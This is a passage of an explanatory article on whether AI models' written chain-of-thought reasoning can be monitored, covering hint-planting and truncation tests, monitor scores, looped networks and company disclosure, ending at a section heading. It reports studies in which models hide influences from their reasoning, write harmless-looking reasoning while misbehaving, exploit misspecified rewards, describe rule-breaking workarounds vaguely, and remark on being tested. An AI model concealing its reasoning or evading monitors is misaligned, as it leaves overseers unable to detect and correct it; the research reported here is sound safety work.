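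The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Korbak and colleagues don't claim that the written reasoning is complete, and Barez and colleagues want people to keep using it for monitoring. The two groups are mostly discussing different uses of it. A doctor who asks why a model recommended a drug needs to know all the main causes of the recommendation. A monitor, a program (usually another language model) that checks the reasoning for misbehaviour, needs only enough signs of it to raise an alarm.

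### Five conditions for relying on the text

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) breaks the monitor's task into five conditions, each depending on the ones before it.

| Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The reasoning exists, and the model needs it for complex problems | Give qualified outsiders the raw text and details of the model's architecture |
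| People can read it | Score how easily a person can follow it, from 0 to 4 |
| It is faithful | Run several tests, each aimed at a different failure |
| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | Measure the share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses |
| Reading it adds something to watching the model's actions | Compare monitors with and without access to the text |

If several of these measures get worse together, the earliest failed condition shows where monitoring first broke down. Davies and Bearman found that by mid-October 2026, each of the five measures was reported by at least one of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but none of the three companies reported all five. Results can change quickly from one model to the next. In September, OpenAI disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra.

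Faithfulness is hard to test because it can fail in at least three ways. A model may settle on an answer first and then write reasons to fit it. It may need the extra computation that writing allows, but write words that don't describe that computation. Or the exact wording may carry information that an ordinary reader can't see. Davies and Bearman ask for a suite of tests because no single test detects all three.

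### Planting a hint

The most common test looks for reasons written to fit an answer. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Pick one of the wrong options and ask again with a hint that points to it, such as a remark that a professor favours it.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer moved to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

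Suppose a hint changes the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40. The acknowledgement rate is 10/40, or 25%. The other 60 questions don't count because the hint did not visibly change the answer. With only 40 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 39%.

Some of the 40 answers might have changed anyway, through ordinary variation between runs. To estimate how many, the researchers ask the 100 questions again *without* the hint and count how often the answer moves to the same option. Say that this happens 8 times. If *p*₁ is the rate with the hint and *p*₀ the rate without it, the hint must account for at least this share of the changed answers:

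*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁ = (0.40 − 0.08)/0.40 = 0.8.

That is 32 of the 40, so the corrected acknowledgement rate is 0.25/0.8, or about 31%. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind this correction, which epidemiologists call the excess fraction. The correction favours the model because the hint may also have influenced some of the answers that chance could have produced, so the true rate may be lower than 31%.

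Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of the test in 2023 without stating any hint. They arranged the multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% when the answer there was wrong. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers.

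Neither of those models was trained in extended reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two that were, adding six kinds of hint to questions from GPQA and MMLU (a broad collection of exam questions). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity did not cause the omissions.

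In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 models he describes as open-weight, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size hardly predicted its rate. For example, Ai2's Olmo 3.1 Think and Alibaba's QwQ both have 32 billion weights, but their rates were 81.0% and 56.3%.

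DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% in Young's experiment, nearly double what Chen and colleagues had found. Young offers three likely reasons: his hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and his judge may have accepted more as an acknowledgement. The effect of the judge is visible in his data, because he scored the same cases in two ways. One method accepted any reasoning that contained a telltale phrase, such as a reference to what the professor believed, and sent the rest to a panel of three language models. The other had Claude Sonnet 4 decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The first method gave an overall rate of 82.6%, against 69.7% for the second. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked first among the 12 models by one method, with 98.9%, and seventh by the other, with 68.3%. An acknowledgement rate therefore means little unless the researchers publish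 the hints and the judge's instructions with it.

The acknowledgement rate also varied with the kind of hint. The reasoning acknowledged only 35.5% of the hints that referred to the model's supposed earlier answer, 53.9% of those that cited a professor, and 79.4% of those that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key. The last figure is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to catch misconduct, although Young worded those hints as instructions to use the stolen information, which probably made a mention more likely.

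Young also searched for keywords in the reasoning and the final answer separately. About 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the answers did. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, 93% of the chains of thought mentioned it and none of the answers did. Young suggests that the models suppress mention of the hint in their answers, but a keyword search can't establish that, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. In either case, a user who sees only the answer learns much less about how the model reached it.

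### What an omission means

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling reasoning unfaithful just because it leaves out a hint. Any short text must omit most of what happens in a network, so the reasoning may be accurate but incomplete. They ran the hint test on three small models, and it classified at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the chains that had failed.

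One of these tests replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain had influenced it and passed the test. In many settings, more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful chains passed, and with a larger model the figure reached 72% for one kind of hint.

Another experiment measured how much a hint affects a model's answer through the written reasoning and how much it does so directly. To measure the effect through the reasoning, the researchers gave the model the question without the hint, together with the reasoning it had written when the hint was there, and checked whether the hinted answer became more likely. To measure the direct effect, they added the hint to the question but kept the reasoning from the run without it. With the professor hint, the two effects were often similar in size. So the reasoning had carried part of the hint's influence without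 mentioning the hint, and it was not just a justification written afterwards.

Their third argument is weaker. They sampled many chains of thought per question and calculated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 90% with 16 samples, which they take as a sign that the model could report the hint but often lacked the room. But if a model mentioned a hint at random in one chain out of ten, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. They reply that the figure barely rose with more samples for other kinds of hint, whereas random mentions should have made it rise for all kinds. The figure would also barely rise if the model almost never mentioned those other hints. Besides, a user normally sees only one chain of thought.

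Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't prove the text had no effect, but the omission may matter more to an auditor. Suppose a model scores a job application lower because the applicant's name is female, and its reasoning is two paragraphs about her lack of leadership experience. Those paragraphs may have lowered the score, but the auditor can't learn from them that the name was the cause.

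A hint test also covers only the factors that researchers thought to plant. A model that acknowledges every hint may still leave out other influences, and how it handles a blatant hint is a poor guide to how it handles subtler ones. Duzan (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, gave models a nudge either with direct instructions to act on it and conceal it, or as a casual aside. The aside still shifted the models' behaviour, but in two of four settings monitors detected it 41 to 46 percentage points less often. Adding the sort of instructions that developers use to reduce bias lowered detection further, to as little as 5%, without removing the influence.

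### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Researchers can also change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In the earlier example, a model multiplied 17 by 24 by writing down 340 and 68 and adding them. A researcher can cut the text after 340 and make the model answer immediately. If the answer is still 408, the model did not need the rest of the text. The researcher can also change 340 to 350 and let the model continue. An answer of 418 shows that the model used the number in the text, while 408 suggests that it got the answer some other way.

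In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-weight model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging four sentences, and cut each one short after every sentence in turn. The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. It did so less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, so most of that reasoning came after the answer was settled.

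To corrupt the reasoning, they had a second model rewrite one sentence to include a mistake, then had the first model continue from there. One problem asked for 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. With the 24% changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. This test ranked the eight tasks in nearly the same order as cutting the reasoning short did.

Two more experiments tested the other ways reasoning can be unfaithful. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots gave the model the same time to compute but no words, and it was no more accurate than when it answered directly. This was evidence against the idea that the model used the time spent writing to do unstated work. Having another model reword the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged, so the exact wording probably did not carry hidden information. Both results come from a 2023 model and may not hold for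 GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says can complete a "greatly expanded" set of tasks with no chain of thought.

Lanham and colleagues had already seen the beginning of this trend. On seven of the eight question sets, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion weights more often than those of one with 175 billion. The larger model could answer more of the questions without written reasoning, so its answers depended less on what it wrote. The researchers suggested choosing a less capable model where faithful reasoning is important. This is sound advice for easy questions, but it lowers accuracy on hard ones.

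A model may have used a reasoning step even if deleting that step leaves its answer unchanged. Barez and colleagues give the example of deleting "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12. The model still answers 12, but it may have several ways to reach that answer and use another when one is removed. A changed answer is ambiguous too, because the edited text may be so unlike the model's own writing that the model behaves erratically. Even if every sentence affects the answer, the text may omit a more important factor, which deleting sentences can't reveal.

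### Predicting behaviour from the reasoning

In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan and colleagues asked how accurately a monitor can predict a specified property of a model's actions. As Bürger and colleagues explain, the property can be an influence (whether a hint changed the answer), a process (whether the model used a certain theorem) or an outcome (whether the program it wrote cheats on a test). The model's written reasoning only has to let the monitor predict the property correctly, even if it doesn't match the computation in every respect.

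A score for this needs to reward the monitor for catching cases and penalise it for false alarms. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, give the formula that Guan and colleagues use when researchers intervene, for instance by adding a hint:

score = TPR × √(TNR₁ × TNR₀).

TPR is the share of affected runs that the monitor flags, divided by *R* as above and capped at 1. TNR₁ is the share of unaffected runs with the hint that the monitor does not flag, and TNR₀ is the share of runs without the hint that it does not flag. In the example of 100 questions, suppose that the monitor flags 10 of the 40 runs with changed answers, the ones whose chains of thought mention the hint. TPR is then 0.31 after the correction. Suppose the monitor also leaves 54 of the 60 runs with unchanged answers unflagged (TNR₁ = 0.90), along with 95 of the 100 runs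 without the hint (TNR₀ = 0.95). The score is 0.31 × √(0.90 × 0.95), or about 0.29.

A monitor that flagged everything would score zero, as it should, but a low score can also come from a monitor whose flags are quite informative when they appear. The careful monitor in the example rarely raises a false alarm but misses most cases, and it scores slightly less than a monitor that tossed a coin for each run, which would score (0.5/0.8) × 0.5, or 0.31. Researchers should therefore publish the separate rates as well as the score.

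Bürger and colleagues leave false alarms out of the score for influence tests, because nobody can be sure which runs were unaffected: a hint may influence the reasoning without moving the answer to the hinted option. They admit that a model could then get a perfect score by describing every fact in the prompt as influential.

The results of prediction tests also depend on the monitor. A weak monitor may miss obvious signs of a property in the reasoning, and a strong one may infer the property from the question alone. Comparing the monitor with one that sees only the model's actions, the fifth of Davies and Bearman's conditions, shows what the reasoning contributes. The result still applies only to the property tested, so a monitor that reliably spots cheating on programming tests may be useless at spotting bias.

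### When the model needs its reasoning and reading it still fails

Until recently, the argument from working memory offered a simple explanation for the mixed results. Emmons and colleagues proposed in 2025 that monitoring works when a model needs its chain of thought to reach an answer, and fails when the model could have answered without it. Turpin's multiple-choice questions would be cases where the model didn't need it.

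Bürger and colleagues found in October 2026 that this is too simple. Their clearest case is a thyroid dataset in which a model must choose among ten conditions from 22 facts about a patient. They kept only the patients for whom the model, Qwen3-8B, had less than a 1% chance of diagnosing correctly without reasoning. That ruled out a diagnosis made before the reasoning and justified afterwards. They then removed one fact at a time and sampled up to 2,000 chains of thought with and without it.

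If a model is right 50% of the time with a fact and 40% without it, the fact must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers, by the same formula as before. This minimum averaged 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for an entry labelled "query on thyroxine". Yet the reasoning almost never presented either fact as influencing the diagnosis. The judge did not count bare repetition of a fact, because models often copy out the whole record at the start. On another medical dataset, the reasoning also understated the influence of sex and age.

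The researchers also tested whether the model had reasoned about the laboratory results and considered the patient's sex only at the last moment, when it had no need to write more. They took reasoning written without the fact and inserted the fact at the point where the model had settled on its answer. This produced only about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. So both facts had most of their effect during the reasoning, presumably by slightly changing many steps, but left hardly any trace in the text.

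These tasks were harmless, and the models were fairly small, with at most 31 billion weights. Emmons and colleagues had found almost perfect monitoring on tasks where the property being monitored probably took a long stretch of reasoning. Bürger and colleagues suspect that monitoring depends mainly on whether the property requires such reasoning, but they have not tested this. If they are right, reading the chain of thought should work best for detecting elaborate plans, such as sabotage, and worst for detecting small, pervasive biases, such as one that leads a model to turn down a visa applicant.

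### How training changes the reasoning

Evidence suggests that penalising bad reasoning is a mistake. Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that when developers included a monitor's assessment of the reasoning in the training reward, models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave.

Korbak and colleagues warn that less direct pressure may have a similar effect. Rewarding short reasoning could cut out steps that a monitor needs. Rewarding answers that look good to people could also lead the model to write reasoning that looks good, because the same weights produce both. They don't rule out all training on the reasoning, since some of it might make models safer, but they want developers to measure how such training affects monitoring.

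A badly specified reward can do damage even if it never touches the reasoning. Young recounts that when Chen and colleagues used training that encouraged a model to exploit hints, its reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Yan and Hewitt studied the problem more systematically in October 2026. They trained three open-weight models on three tasks, once with a reward that matched the instructions and once with a reward that favoured something else:

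- The prompt set a word limit, and the reward went to answers that exceeded it.
- The prompt asked for a fair comparison of two answers that people had liked equally, and the reward favoured the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Claude.
- The prompt asked for a correct program, and the reward went to programs that passed some tests and failed others.

Models trained with the bad rewards did the wrong thing in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for models trained properly. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the violations, and the average score on the formula above was 0.13. On the first task, the models reasoned about how to stay within the limit, but their answers could still be three times the permitted length. Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that models mostly reason about what is in the prompt, and the reward was not in the prompt.

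The rewards in this experiment are cruder than most that arise by accident in real training. The monitor also saw the reasoning but not the answer, and anyone with the answer could have counted its words. The biased comparison is more troubling because a single verdict in favour of Gemini looks ordinary.

Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy. They had a language model look at samples from the training run, guess what the reward favoured, and add that description to the prompts during training. Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The model still wrote the bad program, but its reasoning now contained statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution", which show a reader why.

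*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) instead trains the chain of thought to retain as much information as possible about the output that follows. The reward doesn't include any monitor's verdict, so the model isn't trained to satisfy any particular monitor. The method substantially restored monitorability in models that the researchers had deliberately damaged, and on three benchmarks it made the behaviour of undamaged models easier to predict.

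This kind of training makes the choice of test more important. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) points out that researchers still have no gold standard for faithfulness, because they don't know the model's real reasoning and can measure only proxies. A developer that trains a model to do well on one proxy should use others to evaluate the result.

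## When the reasoning is unwritten or withheld

All the tests described so far require a chain of thought. A model may write little or none because it worked out the answer inside the network, or it may write pages of reasoning that the developer withholds from outsiders. Outsiders see much the same thing in both cases, an answer without its reasoning, but the causes and remedies differ.

### Reasoning inside the network

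Every language model does some latent reasoning, which means computation towards an answer that never becomes text. A model that writes "408" immediately after "17 × 24 =" has multiplied the numbers somewhere in its layers. In an ordinary network, the number of layers limits how many consecutive steps the model can do before it has to write a result down. A looped network, also known as a recurrent-depth network, gets around this limit by using its layers more than once. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, describe the design, which works roughly like this:

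1. The network converts each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers.
2. These numbers pass through the stack of layers, and each layer changes them.
3. An ordinary network now converts the result into a probability for each possible next token. A looped network sends the result back to the first layer and runs it through the same stack again.
4. After a set number of rounds, the looped network also produces its probabilities, and the software picks a token.

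Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small looped model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and normally runs them four times, so each token gets 192 layers of computation although the model stores the weights of only 48. Some designs loop only part of the stack. If *L*₁ layers run once and *L*₂ layers run *T* times, the effective depth is *L*₁ + *T* × *L*₂. For example, a model that runs 8 layers once and 20 layers four times has an effective depth of 88.

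Looping appeals to developers because text carries little information. If a model chooses from 100,000 tokens, each token it writes can carry at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits, back to the first layer. An internal list of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each holds 64,000 bits. But this limit also made text useful to observers. Looping weakens the argument from working memory, because a result from a late layer can return to the first layer without becoming text. A looped network could work out 340 and 68 in one round and add them in the next without writing either number.

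Some research models reason in internal numbers without writing any text, a design called latent reasoning. Davies and Bearman write that nobody has confirmed its use in a leading commercial model, though they expect competition to push developers toward it.

### How much models can do without writing

AISI gives models mathematics competition problems and has them answer without writing out any steps. It then estimates the difficulty at which a model solves half the problems, measured by how long a strong competition student would need. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), AISI's estimates from testing before the September release were 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

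AISI returned to the subject on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports AISI's findings as about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 minutes for the models tested before it. These times describe how hard the problems are for people, not how long the model spends thinking.

The exact figure is uncertain. AISI warned in September that it had little time for testing and that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, by a separate group, covers a wider set of tasks, including puzzles and chains of look-ups. Astra scored close to the maximum on that test, so the group could only narrow the figure to between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same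 researchers had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Even 8 minutes would be ahead of that forecast.

A model that can do some competition mathematics without writing out its reasoning may not do other kinds of reasoning, such as planning to deceive someone, as well. But Astra improved most on tasks that take many steps in sequence, which models used to need written reasoning to do.

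### GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning

Astra normally writes a chain of thought, and OpenAI says it has no plans to offer a version without one. So it matters how much Astra leaves out when it can write its reasoning down. As a test of monitoring, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol read the reasoning of both models and answer questions about what they had done. Sol did worse with Astra's reasoning than with the other model's at most reasoning lengths.

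Most of the gap arose because Astra's chains of thought were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote at length. One exception was a set of health questions, where a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave seemingly independent grounds for them. But Astra's final answers to those questions acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did, so a person who read only the answers would have been better informed than before.

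Astra's wording was also sometimes vaguer. On programming tasks that a model could complete only by breaking a rule, Sol tended to write that it was bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described the same workaround as a normal way of dividing up code. OpenAI did not take this as proof of deliberate concealment. AISI could generally follow Astra's raw reasoning but found it more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases. AISI also had preliminary evidence that the reasoning became harder to read later in long tasks.

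Astra can still be monitored. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that people can also examine a system's actions, outputs and other evidence. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra than with Sol, but monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra.

### Why models write less

The Information reported two days before the launch that Astra used recurrent depth, apparently to a limited extent, according to a TechCrunch story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). OpenAI has not confirmed this. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, feared that OpenAI would increase the looping until the model did nearly all its reasoning out of sight. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that preserving the chain of thought for monitoring was a core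 goal of the company's research.

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether looping might explain the decline. In five of their eight tasks, the prompt contained the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it contained a condition the model was supposed to take into account. A judge model checked whether the reasoning mentioned this information and relied on it. The researchers ran two Ouro models with four, six and eight rounds of looping and compared the scores on the same questions.

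The clearest drops came when the prompt also told the model not to mention the information. For the smaller model, with 1.4 billion weights, the change from four rounds to eight had these effects:

| Task | Four rounds | Eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores on the other five tasks stayed fairly stable. On most tasks the models answered about as well with eight rounds as with four, so a general loss of ability from the extra rounds probably doesn't explain the drops. Yet Wang and colleagues found no evidence that looped models were systematically harder to monitor than ordinary ones of similar size or depth.

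This is thin evidence about a model like Astra. The Ouro models are tiny, and their makers set them to run four rounds, not eight. The comparison with ordinary models also mixes the effect of looping with differences in training data and writing style. The experiment does show that extra looping can reduce what the text reveals on some tasks, and that knowing a network is looped isn't enough to predict whether this will happen.

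OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) looks for causes at every stage of training. Its researchers measured what a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can follow instructions about what its chain of thought contains. They admit both are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. Some architecture changes improved unwritten reasoning, but so did lower perplexity in the base model. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

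Trial-and-error training and training on model-written text increased models' control over their reasoning text. In AISI's tests, Astra obeyed an instruction about its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol, although Astra's control weakened over longer stretches.

The perplexity result is more worrying than the reports about looping because developers can choose not to loop a network but can hardly give up better text prediction, the goal of the first stage of training. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

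Training for monitorability may slow this down. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, the study that rewarded models for informative reasoning, distinguishes among text that lacks the relevant information, text that people can't understand, and text that a monitor misreads. A better monitor can fix a misreading, but it can't recover information that isn't in the text. The researchers don't yet know whether their gains would survive further training or hold up as models do more reasoning without writing it down.

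### What users can see

Most people who use a leading closed model can't read its full reasoning, even when the model writes it out. OpenAI has withheld the raw text since it launched its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and has shown users a model-written summary instead. Anthropic displayed the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, then began summarizing longer reasoning with Claude 4 that May. Google replaced Gemini's raw reasoning with summaries at about the same time. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, such as one from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Ai2, can read every token it produces. Companies change these policies from one model to the next, so researchers who depend on them need the documentation for the exact version they use.

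The companies' most obvious motive is commercial. A rival could send a strong model many thousands of problems, save the reasoning and train its own model to predict that text. The rival's model would then learn the method, which it couldn't get from the answers alone. Davies and Bearman accept this as a legitimate concern.

Withholding reasoning text to prevent copying serves the company more than the public, which might benefit from cheaper competitors. It also gives less protection than it used to, since the best open-weight models are only months behind and show all their reasoning. A company worried about large-scale copying need not refuse a hospital that wants the reasoning behind a few hundred of its own cases. It could release text to known customers in limited amounts and watch for bulk collection.

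Safety is another reason to withhold reasoning. A model sometimes includes dangerous information in its reasoning but not in its answer, so a company that published the reasoning but checked only the answers would release that information. This justifies filtering passages about pathogens, for example, but does little to justify hiding how a model scored a job application.

OpenAI gave a subtler reason in 2024. If customers read the raw text, the company would want it to be polite and inoffensive, and would have to train it to be so. That kind of training backfired for Baker and colleagues, and hiding the text lets the developer avoid it. This is the best of the three arguments, and it explains why a summary might be better than the raw text for an ordinary user. But it depends on the developer not training the raw text this way, which outsiders have trouble checking because they never see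 it. OpenAI says it is "fairly confident" that no significant pressure of this kind acted directly on Astra's reasoning, but the public has only that statement to rely on.

Developers may also come to see value in training a model's reasoning directly. Process supervision, for example, rewards good steps of reasoning as well as good answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies building advanced AI, says in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that this could turn out to be the right approach even if it makes the reasoning less useful to monitors.

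### What a summary loses

When a second model summarises the reasoning, information can be missing because the first model never wrote it down or because the summariser dropped it. Suppose a model's raw reasoning acknowledges a planted hint in 25% of cases, and the summariser keeps the acknowledgement 60% of the time. An outsider who sees only the summaries will measure a rate of 15% and cannot tell which model omitted the acknowledgement in the other cases.

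Some tests don't work on a summary. When researchers cut a chain of thought short or insert a mistake into it, they change text that the model then reads. The model never reads the summary, so editing it can't affect the answer. A readability score would likewise measure the summariser's prose. If Astra's raw reasoning is becoming compressed and obscure, a fluent summary could hide the change from every customer.

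Few studies have directly measured how much harder monitoring becomes without access to the reasoning. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) reports that a monitor's detection rate for unauthorised side tasks rose by over 50 percentage points when it could read GPT-5's reasoning. The benefit was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This may be partly because METR had GPT-5's raw reasoning but only summaries of Claude's. However, monitors also caught Claude very often without its reasoning, so there was less room to improve.

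Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, measured how often Astra's reasoning included a remark that the model was being tested. At one setting the figure was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo could not make the same comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that Astra replaced, because it had never had access to Sol's chain of thought.

Summaries can also be missing. AISI found that OpenAI's standard API supplied them inconsistently, with up to 80% missing on some long tasks. AISI had planned to rely on those summaries in its own monitoring.

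Summaries can be useful because raw reasoning doesn't always help a human reader much. Davies and Bearman point to an OpenAI report that printed plain-language versions of misbehaving agents' reasoning beside the original text. Having both seems clearly best for anyone investigating a case, since they can check the plain-language version against the original.

### What the companies disclose

Davies and Bearman began with 21 possible disclosures about monitorability and scored each on criteria such as how much it would reveal and whether outsiders could verify it. They chose one for each of their five conditions, then checked the three companies' publications against those five disclosures.

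| Disclosure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside access to raw reasoning and architecture | Gave AISI and Apollo raw reasoning for Astra, but has not confirmed the reported architecture | Would generally seek to share architecture where highly relevant to a risk assessment | May grant access to raw reasoning for a specific purpose |
| Readability | Yes, by its own measures | Yes, by its own measures | Yes, on the proposed scale from 0 to 4 |
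| Faithfulness | Some tests | Some tests | Not systematically in its safety reports |
| How well monitors catch harmful behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What reading the reasoning adds | Yes, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking | Yes, on one sabotage test | Yes |

The table makes the situation look better than it is. The companies use different tests and settings, so readers can't tell whose models are easiest to monitor, and outsiders can't repeat most of the results because they come from private evaluations. Davies and Bearman chose not to prescribe particular tests, so that developers could use the best current method and would find it harder to train for a good score. That is sensible, but the figures will remain hard to compare without at least one shared test. The Frontier Model Forum also wants measurement standards.

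Their main proposal is that developers give raw, unsummarised reasoning to qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers and assessors working inside the company. These people would also get enough detail about the architecture to check whether the model reasons by other means. This deals with most of the objections to publication, because auditors bound by contract aren't competitors who could train their own models on the reasoning, and the company wouldn't need to make the text presentable. Such access has precedents, including a pilot assessment in early 2026 in which participating developers gave METR access to internal models and their raw reasoning. Architecture is more sensitive, and Anthropic warns that sharing it carries a high risk of accidental leaks.

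### Whether disclosure keeps reasoning readable

Davies and Bearman hope that regular disclosure would do more than track the decline in readability. It would also hurt the reputation of any company that let its models become unreadable, and show companies that made sacrifices to keep theirs readable whether their competitors were doing the same.

Astra is the obvious test of reputational pressure, and the result is discouraging. OpenAI disclosed the decline on the day it released the model. Critics noticed, and a US senator pressed the company's chief executive about it. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper asking developers to measure and report exactly this. The Stack reported that Tomek Korbak, who also co-wrote that paper and was then at OpenAI, said he was "deeply worried" by the trend and that monitoring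 the chain of thought had no good substitute at present. OpenAI released Astra anyway, and Davies and Bearman concede that reputation alone may not be enough.

OpenAI defends itself by saying that Astra behaves better, so there is less misbehaviour to catch. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The company also extended its monitoring to all outside use in which the model operates tools.

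The defence is reasonable but limited, because some of the evidence for good behaviour comes from tests that the model may recognise as tests. Apollo did not consider Astra's low rate of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way, because the model so often remarked that it was being evaluated and Apollo had only three days. Declining monitorability also makes it harder to find out whether the good behaviour is real. OpenAI says it will not accept further decline beyond a limit without new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations, but it does not specify the limit in the system card.

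Disclosure was still useful, because customers might otherwise have kept relying on Astra's reasoning as they had on Sol's. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have reported similar difficulties with their own recent models, which suggests that companies will publish unwelcome results even when the law doesn't require it. Constantin notes that under the European code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies file such reports with the EU's AI Office, which at least gives a regulator the information.

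But publicity will not reverse a decline that comes from better text prediction unless developers are willing to give up some capability. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI report that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. Public pressure is more likely to influence a discretionary choice such as looping, but outsiders first have to know that a developer has made that choice. In Astra's case, they are still relying on press reports.

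## Examining the network's internal computation

When the written reasoning is missing, vague or secret, anyone with the weights can study the network's computation. Each text the network processes produces a new set of intermediate numbers, called activations. Most of them come from attention layers, which move information between tokens, and from layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes on a single number. A researcher can record every activation, but there may be more than a million for each token, and none of them is labeled.

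### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a model's activations contain a particular piece of information. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model marks women down when it scores job applications, although its reasoning never mentions sex. The auditor could do this:

1. Run several thousand applications through the model, half of them with female names, and save the activations from one layer.
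2. Train the classifier on most of them. If *x* is the list of activations for one application, the classifier learns a list of weights *w* and a constant *b*, and estimates the probability that the name is female as 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*)). Here *w*·*x* means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.
3. Test the classifier on the remaining applications, which should use different names.
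4. Repeat the exercise with shuffled labels. If the classifier still beats chance, something is wrong with the test.

A successful probe shows that the information is present at that layer, but the model may not use it. The name was in the prompt, after all, so it would be odd if no trace of it remained. To find out whether it affects the score, the auditor replaces *x* with

*x*′ = *x* − (*w*·*x*/*w*·*w*)*w*

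and lets the network carry on from there. Since *w*·*x*′ is zero, the classifier can no longer tell men from women. If women's scores then rise, and a random change of the same size has no such effect, the model was probably using the information.

Probes take little compute, but each one tests only for something a researcher has thought to look for. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) expect that coming up with the right hypothesis will often be harder than testing it.

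### Sparse autoencoders

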